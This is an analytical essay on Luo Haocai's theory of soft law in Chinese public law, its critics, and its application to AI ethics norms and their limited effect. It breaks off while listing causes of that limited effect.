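# Luo Haocai's soft-law theory and the governance of AI ethics in China

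## How Luo Haocai made soft law part of Chinese public law, 2005–2009

Chinese public lawyers use the term soft law (软法) for rules of conduct that have practical effects but that the state does not enforce by coercion. Examples include a trade association's code and a government guideline that attaches no penalty to a breach. Rules whose enforcement rests on the state's coercive power are hard law (硬法). Luo Haocai (1934–2018), an administrative lawyer at Peking University, did the most to establish the idea of soft law in Chinese public law. Between 2005 and 2009, he and Song Gongde built a general theory around it, and the title of their book states its main claim, 软法亦法, "soft law is also law". Chinese legal scholars have since used the theory to explain AI ethics norms (人工智能伦理规范), the principles, guidelines and codes that states, associations and firms publish on how to develop and use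 artificial intelligence. The theory appeals to scholars who study these documents because most of them carry no sanction.

Luo was a senior official as well as a legal scholar. Born in Singapore, he joined the anti-colonial movement as a schoolboy. The British colonial government jailed him for more than a year and deported him to China in 1952. He entered Peking University's law school in 1956, joined its staff in 1960 and eventually became a vice president of the university. He was a vice president of the Supreme People's Court from 1995 to 2000 and a vice chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the national body in which the Communist Party consults the smaller parties and other groups, from 1998 to 2008.

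Administrative lawyers knew Luo for the "balance theory", which he proposed in the 1990s. In his account, premodern administrative law imposed duties on subjects, while the law of modern capitalist states restrains officials but makes administration less efficient. Luo wanted administrative law to protect and restrain both the administration's powers and citizens' rights. The theory was influential but controversial. It treated public law as a relation between two active parties, as did the later work on soft law.

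HeinOnline's *Soft Law Governance*, the publisher's brochure for the English translation of the book, lists Song as a professor in the law faculty of the Chinese Academy of Governance. He took his doctorate at Peking University, where he was also managing director of the Soft Law Research Center. He also worked on the economic analysis of administrative law, which may partly explain the book's attention to incentives.

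### The term before Luo

Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The “Soft Law” of the Supreme People’s Court* credits Luo with introducing the concept of soft law to China and developing it there. That seems fair for public law, but Chinese international lawyers knew the term more than twenty years earlier.

In 1983 Li Zerui (李泽锐) took the idea of soft law from European writers on international law in *略论国际经济软法与建立国际经济新秩序的斗争*, an article on soft law in the struggle for a new international economic order. Li used the term for the resolutions, declarations and programmes of international bodies that have no power to legislate. These texts use the conditional or words like "should" and "as far as possible", and leave much of their content vague. States follow them voluntarily and commit no legal wrong if they do not. Pressure, mostly from public opinion, takes the place of sanctions. Li also regarded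 these rules as provisional, since they could become hard law if a state wrote them into its own legislation or if they grew into international custom.

One of Li's cases shows how a code without legal force can help workers get part of what they ask for. The American company Badger decided to close its Belgian subsidiary. Belgian law required severance pay, but Badger preferred to let the subsidiary go bankrupt. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had adopted a voluntary code for multinational companies in 1976, and its investment committee interpreted the code to mean that a parent company could, in some circumstances, have a moral duty towards its subsidiary's debts. The company, the Belgian unions and the Belgian government then negotiated. The unions' claim came down from 220 million Belgian francs to 120 million, and Badger paid 25 million.

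Li argued that rich countries offered poor ones soft rules to avoid binding rules, and that poor countries should learn to avoid soft rules or turn them to their own use. Very little of this suspicion remains in Luo's work, which mostly presents soft law as a sign of a more cooperative state.

Luo's theory also drew on foreign scholarship. In *通过软法的治理* ("Governance through soft law"), Luo and Bi Honghai (罗豪才 and 毕洪海, 2006) surveyed the foreign literature on soft law, its critics and its relation to hard law, and asked how administrative law should respond. Chinese scholars most readily accepted a foreign definition, from the legal scholar Francis Snyder, who defined soft law as rules of conduct that in principle have no legally binding force but do have practical effects. Luo and Song added the claim that these rules belong inside the general concept of law, and they revised that concept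 to include them.

### The definition they had to revise

The standard Chinese definition of law left no such room. Luo Pengxing's early survey of the subject, *软法* (罗鹏兴, 2008), quotes it from a 1982 textbook by the legal theorist Sun Guohua. Under this definition, law expresses the will of the ruling class, as determined by material conditions. The state makes or recognises law and enforces it through coercive power. The purpose of law is to protect and develop the social relations and order that favour the ruling class. In Luo Pengxing's reading, traditional theory treated state coercion as the fundamental mark of law.

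Parts of this formula drew criticism well before anyone in Chinese public law wrote about soft law. In *略论法的概念和法的质的规定性*, an essay on the concept of law, Zhang Zonghou (张宗厚, 1986) objected to the class element. Zhang reasoned that a definition built on class struggle no longer fitted China, because the country no longer had exploiting classes as classes and law had moved from political struggle into economic development and scientific research. This objection did not affect the coercive element, which Luo and Song later challenged.

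Luo and Song kept the textbook definition of law that Sun's students had learned, but roughly as a definition of hard law, which they treated as one kind of law. A later study of rural forestry reform by He Donghang (贺东航), *“软法”在推动农村林权制度改革实施中的功能和作用*, repeats the definition almost word for word and applies it to hard law alone.

### The argument of 软法亦法

The argument begins with a change in who runs public affairs. In a 2005 article, Luo and Song distinguished three models. Under state management, the state alone manages public affairs, behind closed doors, and instructions go only one way. Under public management, the state shares the work with self-governing social organisations, but instructions still come mostly from above. Public governance (公共治理) adds broad participation by citizens and is open and two-way. The parties normally negotiate, and the authorities use unilateral, coercive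 measures only when necessary. Wang Ruixue's (王瑞雪) *公共治理视野下的软法工具* (2020) traces Chinese soft-law theory to this background and cites the 2005 article for the slogan that public governance calls for the rule of soft law.

The book was published in 2009 and translated into English by Ben Armour and Tang Hailong as *Soft law governance* (Luo and Song, 2013). Its opening chapter criticises what the translators call the "state control paradigm", which treats law as an instrument the state uses to control society. Luo and Song hold that the spread of public governance has put this paradigm in crisis. If associations, residents' committees and firms now share in governing, many of the rules that organise public life come from bodies that have no police, and a theory that recognises only state commands leaves those rules out.

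A 2006 essay on taking soft law seriously also warned that public governance revives the power of social organisations, which can degenerate into despotism. The essay argued that hard law was too rigid to guard against this, so more soft law was needed to discipline the organisations. Otherwise, part of public life would have no law at all. On this reasoning, soft law limits power as well as making state control lighter, much as the balance theory would lead one to expect.

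Chinese writers on soft law distinguish a rule's validity (效力), the quality by which people ought to follow it, from its effectiveness (实效), the degree to which they do. Implementing a law means turning its validity into effectiveness. *论软法的实施机制* (Shen Kui 沈岿, 2024), an article on how soft law takes effect, reports the book's position that the backing of state force is indispensable to implementing law, but that the connection between the two is not a necessary one. Luo and Song's wording is awkward, but they seem to mean that a legal system could not do without state force, even though many particular rules take effect without it. If so, the textbook was wrong to treat reliance on state force as a feature of law in general, when only some laws rely on it.

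Luo and Song then rewrite the textbook definition of law. They replace the will of the ruling class with an expression of the public will, and state coercion as the sole guarantee with "public coercion" (公共强制) and "self-discipline" (自律). Public coercion is broader than state coercion because it appears to include pressure from society and its organisations as well as the force of the state. Self-discipline means that people follow a rule without anyone pressing them to. A rule backed by either can then be law, which makes hard and soft law two kinds of law.

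Their 2006 essay had already defined hard law as the norms that need state coercion to secure their implementation. It defined soft law as laws whose structure of validity may be incomplete and which do not need state coercion, but which can produce effects in society. A clause is incomplete, for example, if it imposes a duty but attaches no consequence to breaking it. Because the definition includes social effect, a code that everyone ignores would presumably not count as soft law.

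### Six grounds of obedience

The weight of the revision rests on a list. Luo and Song name six grounds on which a person may comply with a legal rule, and a village covenant against dumping waste in the stream can illustrate them. A villager may keep the covenant because:

- everyone else does, and she follows them out of habit;
- she approves of the rule;
- the village rewards tidy households;
- her neighbours would talk;
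- the villagers' committee, an organisation to which she belongs, leans on her;
- she fears that the state will use force against her, or threaten to.

The authors group these grounds into four ways in which law takes effect: voluntary obedience, habitual obedience, obedience under social coercion and obedience under state coercion. Without state force, only the last ground on the list disappears. Shen confirms that fear of state force applies only to hard law and that all the other grounds can operate for soft law.

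The list does establish that people can comply without state coercion, and often do. The five surviving grounds are not equally useful for judging how likely people are to comply with a given rule. Habit, as Shen observes, cannot explain how a new rule wins its first followers, because it depends on others already following the rule. Approval is a weak motive where compliance is burdensome and a breach has no consequences. A rule meant to change what people do depends mostly on incentives and the two kinds of pressure, and Shen complains that the book discusses these in theory but contains little about how they operate for soft law in practice. People also follow fashions and family customs on several of the same grounds, which is one source of the later dispute over whether "law" is the right word.

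### What soft law is for, and where it stops

In a 2006 survey of foreign work, Luo and Bi listed five functions of soft law, presumably drawing in part on that work. First, when a problem has no ready solution, soft law can involve people whom hard law overlooks and use what they know. Second, when a mandatory rule would backfire because the desired standard is too far from social reality, a minimum standard raised gradually may work better. Third, decision-makers who disagree fiercely can settle a rule's content and decide later whether to make it binding. Fourth, a soft rule may allow a compromise where ideology blocks a hard one. Fifth, an open and flexible procedure makes negotiation easier and the resulting arrangement more legitimate.

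Nearly all of these describe situations in which a hard rule is premature or out of reach. They give a reason to start with soft law, but much less reason to stay with it once knowledge has improved and the disagreement has eased. According to Li's article, rich countries had used soft rules for the fourth function in their dealings with poor ones.

Discussing Chinese public policies in 2008, Luo acknowledged that soft norms are less stable than hard law and regulate less, though they are more flexible. He and Song did not want soft law to govern alone. The book has a section on the boundaries of soft-law governance and another on how to guarantee its legitimacy, and it ends by arguing for combining soft and hard law.

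### How much soft law there is

Luo and Song also tried to measure soft law. Their book contains nearly fifty tables and figures, including a series that compares soft and hard norms in eight domains of Chinese regulation. These domains include market oversight, urban and rural development, judicial and administrative management, and a combined domain of public finance, taxation and finance. They compare the share of soft norms across domains and across levels of the legal hierarchy. HeinOnline lists the tables by title but does not give the ratios or the rule Luo and Song used to classify norms as soft.

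The rule matters because it affects how one treats statutory clauses that carry no sanction. Chinese statutes contain many of them, such as clauses by which the state "encourages" an activity. Ma Xiaohong (马小红, 2017), in *“软法”定义*, summarises the book's classes of soft law. The first consists of norms in state legislation that guide, exhort, reward or declare without compelling. The others are non-mandatory norms created by state organs, the self-discipline rules of political organisations and the self-governing rules of social communities. Jiang Ming'an, another public lawyer who wrote on soft law in 2006, likewise counted clauses without stated legal liability as soft law, calling them the soft law within hard law.

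Luo and Song therefore very likely counted such clauses as soft law, especially since comparing levels of the legal hierarchy requires counting norms within statutes and regulations. Shen Kui (沈岿, 2023) makes the same point about the mainstream theory in *自治、国家强制与软法*. He argues that its test of state coercion classifies the flexible norms of state law as soft law, a result he goes on to criticise. A count on this basis measures how much of Chinese legislation carries no sanctions, not how much governing is done by the codes of associations and firms. Market oversight, for example, could have a high share of soft norms and still have a very strict regulator.

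### Mixed governance and the Tokyo speech

On 16 May 2008, a year before the book came out, Luo explained the theory to a foreign audience at a symposium on human rights in China. The Tokyo Foundation's *The Consultative Mechanism in China's Social Transformation* (2008) contains the speech in English, and China Daily ran a shorter version a week later, titled *Market moulds state and social monoliths* (Luo 2008). He said that public governance could follow a hard-law model, a soft-law model or a mixed one, and that many countries were moving towards the mixed model, knowingly or not. Mixed governance is his name for governing an area with both soft and hard law. He said the two kinds of law "complement and replace each other and are interactive".

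China had come to combine hard and soft law in its own way. Its reformers worked by trial and error, including in model zones for economic reform, while the country's system of hard law was still incomplete. Public policies filled the gap. Luo described these policies as an important form of soft law, produced through consultation, and said that they are "usually experimental and often come into being before the hard law".

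This claim puts the policy documents of a powerful state in the same category as a village covenant because neither is legally binding. But a ministry that issues a policy also grants licences and appoints officials, and the people who receive the policy know this. Similarly, the Supreme People's Court, on which Luo had served, issues summaries of its conferences to the lower courts. Judges may not cite these summaries as the basis of a judgment, but according to Supreme People's Court Monitor, the lower courts generally follow them. Soft law of this sort has many practical effects, but pressure from an organisation, the fifth of the six grounds, probably explains more of them than consultation does.

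Luo preferred to stress consultation. One of his main examples was the CPPCC, where he had been a vice chairman until two months earlier. He said its work depends mainly on self-discipline, mutual discipline and public opinion, without state compulsion, and that such gentle methods regularly achieve more lasting results than strict regulations.

Luo's fullest example of mixed governance was environmental protection. The government had used hard measures, improving its environmental legislation, closing many companies with outdated production facilities and punishing serious violations. It also used soft measures, running publicity campaigns, including a Common Action to Conserve Energy and Reduce Emissions, and promoting environmental standards. Social groups wrote action guides for their members. Luo reported that energy consumption per unit of production fell by 2.37% in 2007 and that discharges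 of chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, fell for the first time in recent years.

Those figures cover the soft and hard measures together, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the action guides and how much from shutting factories. Even the soft measures involved some compulsion, since the English text says the government "clearly requires" enterprises to make a conscious effort to take part voluntarily.

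## Whether soft law is law: the objections and the replies

In 2012 Yang Haikun and Zhang Kaijun (杨海坤, 张开俊) disputed the slogan 软法亦法 ("soft law is also law") in an article on how soft law had entered Chinese domestic law. They thought the theory dangerous because it rules out judicial remedy in advance. Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui (曾雄, 梁正, 张辉, 2024) take up the objection in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路*, an article on improving the soft-law governance of AI. They connect it with a practical weakness of soft rules, which is that regulators cannot base enforcement on them and judges cannot base decisions on them.

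A court normally hears both sides before it decides whether a rule supports a claim. If soft law means rules that the state does not enforce, the definition rules out any claim based on soft law before anyone has sued. Suppose a trade association's code promises that a person will review every automated refusal of credit, and a member firm ignores the promise. The refused customer can point to a rule that Luo and Song call law, but has nowhere to enforce it.

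The strength of the objection depends on how soft law is defined. Wang defines it as legal norms whose implementation *cannot* be secured by state coercion, which does exclude the courts. Luo and Song wrote in 2006 that soft law does not *need* state coercion, which leaves a judge free to give a soft rule some effect. Zeng and colleagues themselves mention judicial recognition as one way soft law becomes hard. A court might use the association's code to decide how much care a reasonable lender takes. But the customer would then win under the existing law on care, or because the code had become hard law. Yang and Zhang are therefore right that soft law alone doesn't supply a remedy, although the theory doesn't rule one out.

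### Statutory clauses without sanctions

Zeng and colleagues reject Jiang Ming'an's category of soft law within hard law, which covers the clauses of statutes and regulations that state no legal liability. They argue that the category makes soft law so broad that its border with hard law blurs, which could unsettle the legal system and keep soft law from serving its own function. In their view, if a state body made a legal document and coercive force backs it, the whole document is hard law and there is no need to classify its clauses separately.

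China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, encourage industry organisations to strengthen self-discipline and to set up industry standards, codes and systems of self-management. Jiang would call this clause soft law, because an association that writes no standard has broken no duty. But for Zeng and colleagues it is hard law because of the document it appears in. The same sentence in a ministry's policy paper would be soft law, since they count non-legislative guidelines and policies as soft law when the state does not enforce them.

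Neither label fits the clause very well. Zeng and colleagues report that it "runs idle" in practice because no detailed rules put it into operation. Their test therefore classes as hard law a clause that nobody can breach and nobody carries out. Jiang's label also fits poorly if soft law must produce effects in society, as Luo and Song require. Shen's 2023 article concludes that some norms are neither soft nor hard law, and this clause may be one of them.

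Jiang's approach also requires careful reading, because the liability for breaking one clause may appear in another chapter. Scholars still disagree about how to do it. *《档案法》效力性质研究的理论反思* (2025), an article on whether China's Archives Law is soft or hard, re-examines earlier work on the law's clauses on the definition of archives, hidden risks to their security, and the purpose of the statute. It finds the earlier methods and conclusions inaccurate. The faults it lists include poor use of connecting words as evidence, neglect of the statute's structure, and misuse of the original soft-law theory. It still considers clause-by-clause analysis suitable.

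Jiang's test is more useful for predicting what will happen to someone who disregards a particular clause. Zeng and colleagues' test is better for seeing how strictly the state regulates a field, since a strict regulation that also contains some encouragement is still strict.

Shen also found the border unclear on the other side, among the rules of associations. The mainstream theory counts all of these rules as soft law because associations govern themselves. Shen replies that self-government does not exclude state coercion, which can be indirect or held in reserve. Many associations' rules are valid because a higher legal norm authorises them, and the state ultimately secures their implementation. For example, a member who refuses to pay an association's fine may face a court order.

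This criticism applies to Luo and Song's revised definition of law, which relied on a "public coercion" wider than the state's. Shen argues that where the state holds the monopoly on legitimate force, an association's power over its members contains no separate "social coercion". If so, some of what Luo and Song attribute to organisational pressure is indirect state coercion. The argument seems weaker against informal pressure, such as neighbours' gossip about a villager's rubbish, which needs no backing from a court.

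### Validity, binding force and regularity

In *軟法與常態化的國家治理*, an article on soft law and normalised state governance, Zhang Yan (張龑, 2016) objects to the concepts Chinese scholars use to define soft law. Legal theory usually starts from the relation between law and morality and identifies law by what people ought to do. Zhang Yan thinks this leaves out how legal norms become reality, and finds two confusions in the scholars' definitions.

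One distinction is between the validity of a norm and its binding force, which is most naturally understood as the hold the norm has on people. A statute that attaches no penalty to a duty is as valid as any other statute, though its hold may be weak. Luo and Song's 2006 definition seems to confuse the two, since it describes soft law as having an incomplete structure of *validity* when such a clause instead lacks a consequence. Anyone who treats the two as the same will conclude that a rule without legally binding force has no validity, and that soft law is therefore not law at all.

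The other confusion is between regularity (常規性) and coerciveness. People may regularly follow a rule without anyone forcing them, so regular conduct is poor evidence of coercion. Zhang Yan describes soft law as a combination of regularity, its core feature, and normativity, the "ought" in a rule. While a new norm is replacing an old one, some regular practice continues. This account fits the experimental policies that Luo described in Tokyo, which guided officials and firms before the legislature had settled on a statute.

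This largely succeeds as a correction of the definitions, but as an account of soft law it fits established practice better than new codes, because a code published last month has no regular practice behind it. Regularity also doesn't show that a practice deserves to continue, since officials can take bribes regularly. Zhang Yan needs the normative half of the combination to exclude such cases, which raises the question of where a soft rule gets its "ought".

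### Soft law as a way round legislation

A regulator may find it easier to issue guidance and leave firms to guess the consequences of ignoring it than to consult on, draft and publish a formal regulation. Zeng and colleagues describe this as achieving hard regulation through soft law, and warn that it lets regulators avoid normal legislative procedure and overreach.

Wang, who favours soft tools, shares the worry. Informal measures can conceal arbitrary intrusions on people's rights, and they are more likely to be unlawful because they bypass formal procedure. People may obey a soft measure because they expect a harsher one if they refuse. An incentive can also work like a penalty, since a firm that does not receive a benefit its competitors get may be as badly off as if the state had punished it. Wang argues for restraint in the system of joint rewards and penalties for creditworthiness,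 which combines publicity campaigns with damage to reputation and loss of eligibility. New tools of this kind often have no direct basis in statute.

In a 2010 preface that Wang quotes, Luo acknowledged this danger, writing that soft law, like hard law, can be good or bad. When he spoke of soft law in general, he meant the good kind, which people make through broad consultation and participation, but he conceded that soft law in practice does not always meet that standard. He therefore wanted it to be subject to the constitution and the limits of hard law, including the protection of basic rights and the principle that only statute may regulate certain matters.

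Zeng and colleagues turn similar limits into procedures. Government bodies should make soft law only with authorisation, publish lists of their powers and responsibilities, submit to stricter review and listen widely to public opinion. Associations, AI companies and standards bodies should file their rules with the regulator, so that unlawful ones can be revised or repealed. Associations' rules should also be reviewed for their effect on competition.

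A case from the car industry shows why they want that last check. In July 2023 the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers and sixteen carmakers, including BYD and Tesla, signed a pledge on fair competition that included a promise not to disrupt the market with abnormal prices. Members of the public asked whether competitors could lawfully make each other that promise, and the association deleted the clause as contrary to the spirit of the Anti-Monopoly Law. A review before signing would probably have found the problem.

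The safeguards seem to constrain associations more than ministries. An association would file its code with a regulator that has no part in the bargain, but Zeng and colleagues do not say which body would review a regulator's own guidelines. Review also takes time, and they recommend soft law partly because its makers can draft it quickly and simply. A ministry could fairly reply that guidance with a full set of hearings and checks takes nearly as long to make as a regulation. Still, the slower procedure seems worth having where firms cannot realistically refuse to comply.

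### Legal pluralism and the rites

Luo and Zhou Qiang (周强) defended soft law by appealing to legal pluralism and Chinese tradition. Legal pluralists hold that several bodies of norms govern a society at once, and that only some of them are state law. Zeng and colleagues rely on the same view. They grant that a rule with no legally binding force should not count as law in the literal sense, but they widen "law" to include social norms.

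Pluralism shows that the wider usage is respectable, but not where law ends, since family customs and fashions are social norms too. Wang tries to draw the line by describing soft law as government by rules, which emphasizes normativity and reason and so differs from morality and feeling. This would exclude fashion, but it would less easily exclude the rules of a large family that writes them down and discusses them every New Year.

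Ma develops the argument from tradition. She treats the rites (礼) as mostly soft law and state decrees (法) as hard law. The rites were the ceremonies, ethics and customary duties that Confucians put at the centre of government. In her account, the early dynasties governed mainly by rites. The Qin, which unified China in 221 BC, relied on hard law and severe punishment and lasted only sixteen years. From the mid-Han dynasty onwards, rulers combined the two and gave priority to the rites. The Han scholar Dong Zhongshu, for instance, used a Confucian classic to argue that an adoptive father should not be punished for hiding a son who had committed a crime.

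Ma draws on this to define soft law as forming from the bottom up, having a broad social base and resting on a shared view of what law should be. She writes that people follow it from the heart. Her definition is narrower than Luo and Song's, since it fits a village covenant but hardly fits the government policies that Luo called an important form of soft law.

Ma's own evidence makes the rites look less soft than she suggests. She quotes the Han formula that whoever departs from the rites enters the domain of punishment. She also cites the community drinking ceremony as an example of soft law. Each winter the county authorities gathered gentry and villagers to hear state-written speeches about human relations and the law. But the Qing text she reproduces bars lawbreakers from the table and makes any breach of that rule punishable as a violation of state regulations.

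Zhang Weiying and Deng Feng (张维迎, 邓峰, 2020) offer a more careful version of the parallel in *国家的刑法与社会的民法*, an economic analysis of rites and law. They too reject equating law with state law. They divide the old system by who enforced it. The state alone enforced penal law, while society enforced the rites, which they regard as a kind of civil law, through many dispersed means. On this account the rites were law and were enforced, though not mainly by officials. This supports Luo and Song's claim that law can work without direct state force, but it gives less support to the idea that soft law is gentle.

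### Shen Kui's account of validity as persuasion

In a 2022 article, Shen Kui gave a more direct answer to where a soft rule gets its "ought", and he summarises it at the start of his 2024 article. He argues that the validity of soft law lies in its power to bind by persuasion rather than coercion. A soft rule has this validity if it does not conflict with hard law or its principles and spirit, and if it broadly matches what a given community understands and expects as a better "public good" (公共善).

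The persuasive force of a rule that meets both conditions still varies with the authority of the issuing body, how far people accept the public good the rule aims at, and how much consultation and communication went into the drafting. A safety code that a respected engineering body wrote after long discussion with firms and users would bind more strongly than the same code from an unknown consultancy.

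The carmakers' pledge illustrates the first condition. The signatories may well have thought stable prices were good for the industry, but the clause conflicted with the spirit of competition law, so on Shen's account it had no validity however many firms signed. The second condition is harder to apply because it depends on whose expectations count. Carmakers and car buyers may have different ideas of a better public good, and a rule can fit one group's idea but conflict with the other's.

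Shen's theory answers the argument that a rule without sanctions cannot establish what anyone ought to do. People regularly accept that they ought to do something because the reasons are good and the body giving them has earned some trust. The theory is less successful at showing that such a rule is *law*. A hospital leaflet telling patients to exercise more appears to pass both tests, since it conflicts with no statute and serves a widely shared idea of the public good, yet few people would call it law. The issuer's authority might have distinguished soft law from the leaflet, but Shen uses it to measure the strength of a rule, not to decide whether the rule is law.

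European scholars also connect soft law with persuasion. *Persuasive rather than ‘binding’ EU soft law* (2022) starts from the premise that the European Commission's soft-law instruments need good arguments to be effective, because persuaded addressees are more likely to comply. This premise concerns effectiveness, whereas Shen's claim concerns validity, and he distinguishes the two.

This separation means that a new code can be valid without yet being soft law in the full sense. Soft law must have practical effects, but most soft rules are meant to change what people do, which takes time after publication. Shen speaks of a proposed soft law that may develop into a real one, and considers it too idealistic to expect good reasons alone to bring this about, because those who bear the cost of compliance may lose out to competitors who don't.

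## How scholars applied the theory to AI ethics norms, 2017–2024

Shen's 2024 article used AI ethics norms as a case study of how soft rules come to have effects. China had produced many such norms by then. In July 2017 the State Council, the central government, published a plan for developing a new generation of AI. The plan called for ethics norms and set a timetable for them, but contained none. In January 2018 a state standards institute published a white paper with a few brief principles, including transparency and matching powers to responsibilities.

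Many more norms appeared in 2019. *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究*, an article on the ethical supervision of AI in China by Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen (刘露, 杨晓雷, 高文, 2021), describes two sets of principles from that year. In May the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several universities and institutes issued the fifteen Beijing AI Principles. In June a national expert committee on AI governance published eight principles: harmony, fairness, inclusiveness, privacy, safety, shared responsibility, open cooperation and agile governance. Between these two publications, an industry alliance circulated a draft self-discipline convention, which it soon invited companies to sign.

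In September 2021, the expert committee issued a more extensive set of ethical norms for AI. Its six basic norms are to advance human welfare, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and improve ethical literacy. The document also gives more detailed norms for managing, developing, supplying and using AI.

Zeng and colleagues sort Chinese soft law on AI into five types:

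- national policy documents, such as the 2021 ethical norms;
- industry and technical standards, such as a procedure for labelling the data used in machine learning;
- associations' conventions and compliance guides, such as a 2021 self-discipline convention on the algorithms of internet services;
- joint appeals, such as the Payment and Clearing Association's call in April 2023 for caution in using ChatGPT;
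- companies' own codes, such as the AI application principles that Megvii, a face-recognition company, published in July 2019.

This typology shows who issues soft law and in what form, but not how much influence a document has. Standards are a special case because a regulation can give them legal force by citing them. Zeng and colleagues complain that Chinese regulations cite standards too rarely. The 2021 rules on car data, for example, treat heart rhythm as a biometric feature, although the national standards on biometrics leave it out.

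### Why soft law seemed to suit AI

Shen gives five reasons why AI still needs soft law. Four resemble advantages that the American legal scholar Marchant had already listed in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Marchant called soft law a second-best solution that is often the only one available.

The first reason is speed. Technology changes faster than legislatures and regulators can respond, which Marchant calls the pacing problem, whereas an association can write or revise a code without formal procedure. The argument is weaker for China than for the United States, because Chinese regulators can evidently make hard law quickly when they want to. China's interim measures on generative AI, which are binding, took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT.

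Soft law can also be adapted to different technologies. "AI" covers so many systems that a uniform statute may suit few of them. Shen gives the example of face recognition, which critics had faulted for recognising black people poorly. Microsoft advertised its efforts to improve recognition across skin colours, but some commentators feared that better recognition would harm black communities, which had long been targets of surveillance. A general duty of accuracy would not settle that disagreement. A guideline for a particular use might at least address it, though its drafters would still have to decide whose objection counts.

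The third advantage is cooperative trial, in which several codes exist side by side and companies, engineers and officials can learn which of them work. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, identified about 120 issues raised by autonomous systems and offered recommendations that companies could choose from. But a company may struggle to tell which of many overlapping codes to follow, and Shen counts this confusion among the reasons the codes fail.

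Shen calls the fourth advantage factual pressure. If nearly everyone accepts a code's requirements, a company that refuses to follow them has to explain itself, even though it has broken no law. This is the only one of Shen's advantages missing from Marchant's list, and it resembles the social pressure that Luo and Song included among their grounds for obedience.

Finally, soft law can reach across borders, while a state's statutes mostly apply only within its own. European Union law influences companies elsewhere, but Shen points out that it directly binds only those that want to enter the European market, and that other legislatures rarely copy it outright. A shared code could cover companies outside that market if they adopt it.

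### How the norms worked in China

Zeng and colleagues found that Chinese practice had few of the qualities that are supposed to make soft law attractive. Soft law on AI was mostly top-down. Megvii, Alibaba and Tencent issued principles and set up ethics committees after state policy called for ethical governance. Zeng and colleagues found no published review cases or transparency reports from the committees, so outsiders could not tell what the committees did.

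Many of the texts were also too vague to use. Associations' appeals often repeated general legal principles, and companies seldom told one internet industry association that its dozens of conventions and appeals had helped. Consultation was limited too. Standards bodies tended to draft with people they already knew and invite public comment after the text was settled, which left small companies with little say. This is a serious criticism by the theory's own standards, because Luo had presented consultation as the strength of soft law.

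The more encouraging case involves rules backed by a regulation. To meet the requirements of the interim measures on generative AI, the platforms Zhihu, Douyin and Xiaohongshu wrote rules for labelling AI-generated content and developed tools to apply them. As soft law, these rules supplied the working detail for a hard-law requirement.

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the weak legal footing of industry soft law with the carmakers' pledge of July 2023, from which the industry's association soon deleted a promise on pricing. Within days, the pledge tested whether a soft rule was legal and whether it would hold in practice, though it did not concern AI. Tesla had begun cutting its prices in China in late 2022, and other brands had followed. According to Digitimes, the association organised the non-binding pledge under the direction of the industry ministry.

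The deleted promise was one of four commitments and lasted two days. When the association withdrew it, it urged its members to set their prices independently (Fortune, 2023). Commitments such as avoiding deceptive marketing (Yicai Global) did not raise the same problem.

By then Tesla had offered new customers a cash rebate, the day after signing the pledge. In August it cut prices again, as did Geely and Leapmotor (Fortune, 2023). The clause lasted two days, too short a time to test it fairly, and a rebate may not count as an abnormal price. Still, competition for customers seems to have mattered more than the association's and a ministry's backing for the pledge.

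The ministry's role also complicates Zeng and colleagues' proposal that associations file their rules with a regulator, because a regulator that has helped arrange a pledge is poorly placed to review it. The competition authority would be a better choice. An official guide to pricing in the car industry, 汽车行业价格行为合规指南, warns manufacturers that fixing prices together carries major legal risk. It also calls on associations to strengthen self-discipline, so they need to know what kinds of self-discipline would amount to a cartel.

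### The evidence for an effectiveness deficit

Shen uses the term "effectiveness deficit" (实效赤字) for the gap between the effort put into AI ethics norms and their small effect. His evidence comes mainly from Europe and the United States.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin and Zurich, compiled the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, which lists guidelines on automated decision-making. Haas and Gießler (2020), in *In the realm of paper tigers*, reported that only ten of more than 160 documents had practical enforcement mechanisms. They added that Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement the IEEE's guidelines, although many of their engineers were IEEE members. The inventory covers an early wave of codes. It was last updated in April 2020 and closed to submissions in April 2024.

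A larger survey at Arizona State University found 634 soft-law programmes on AI published by the end of 2019, according to *Soft law 2.0*, a summary of the survey on the OECD's AI website. Zeng and colleagues cite the survey as finding that 60% listed no means of enforcement or implementation. About 40% therefore did, compared with roughly 6% in the AlgorithmWatch inventory. The difference is probably due to what the researchers counted, since the Arizona survey's mechanisms include staff training and internal procedures. Both figures describe what organisations wrote down, which does not show whether they followed it.

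Shen's other main source, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined joining a company as a lead developer and responded to eleven short ethical dilemmas, such as whether to take code home on a personal drive. For each, they could choose one of two actions or answer that they were unsure.

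The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. They told one group that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture, and the other that the backbone was the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The second group also saw a short version of the code. The groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the eleven dilemmas, among either students or professionals. Excluding students who had barely looked at the background material did not change this result.

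Shen concludes that ethics codes have no substantial effect on software development, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. Both groups had heard that the company valued ethics, so the comparison shows only what the text of a code adds to that message. The sample was small, the participants said what they would do in imagined situations, and the code covered computing in general rather than AI. Several earlier studies in other fields had found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, though others had found no effect.

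One incidental result is more promising. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software cheated emissions tests. None of them said they would write such software, while some of the other students were willing to. A memorable example of harm may influence behaviour more than a list of principles, although these students may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

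Shen himself thinks the norms have had some effect. Google has published yearly reports on how it applies its AI principles, which at least exposes it to criticism, though he notes that no neutral party has assessed the reports. He also sees progress on narrower problems. A team led by Timnit Gebru proposed datasheets that record why and how a training dataset was assembled, and Microsoft, Google and IBM began trying them internally.

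### Why the codes changed so little

Shen lists seven causes of the deficit. Two are that the texts are abstract and that they overlap or contradict one another. Two more concern a company's incentives: nobody can force it to comply, and compliance may take money and time while a competitor moves ahead. Shen relies for the economic argument on Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), which compares 22 guidelines.

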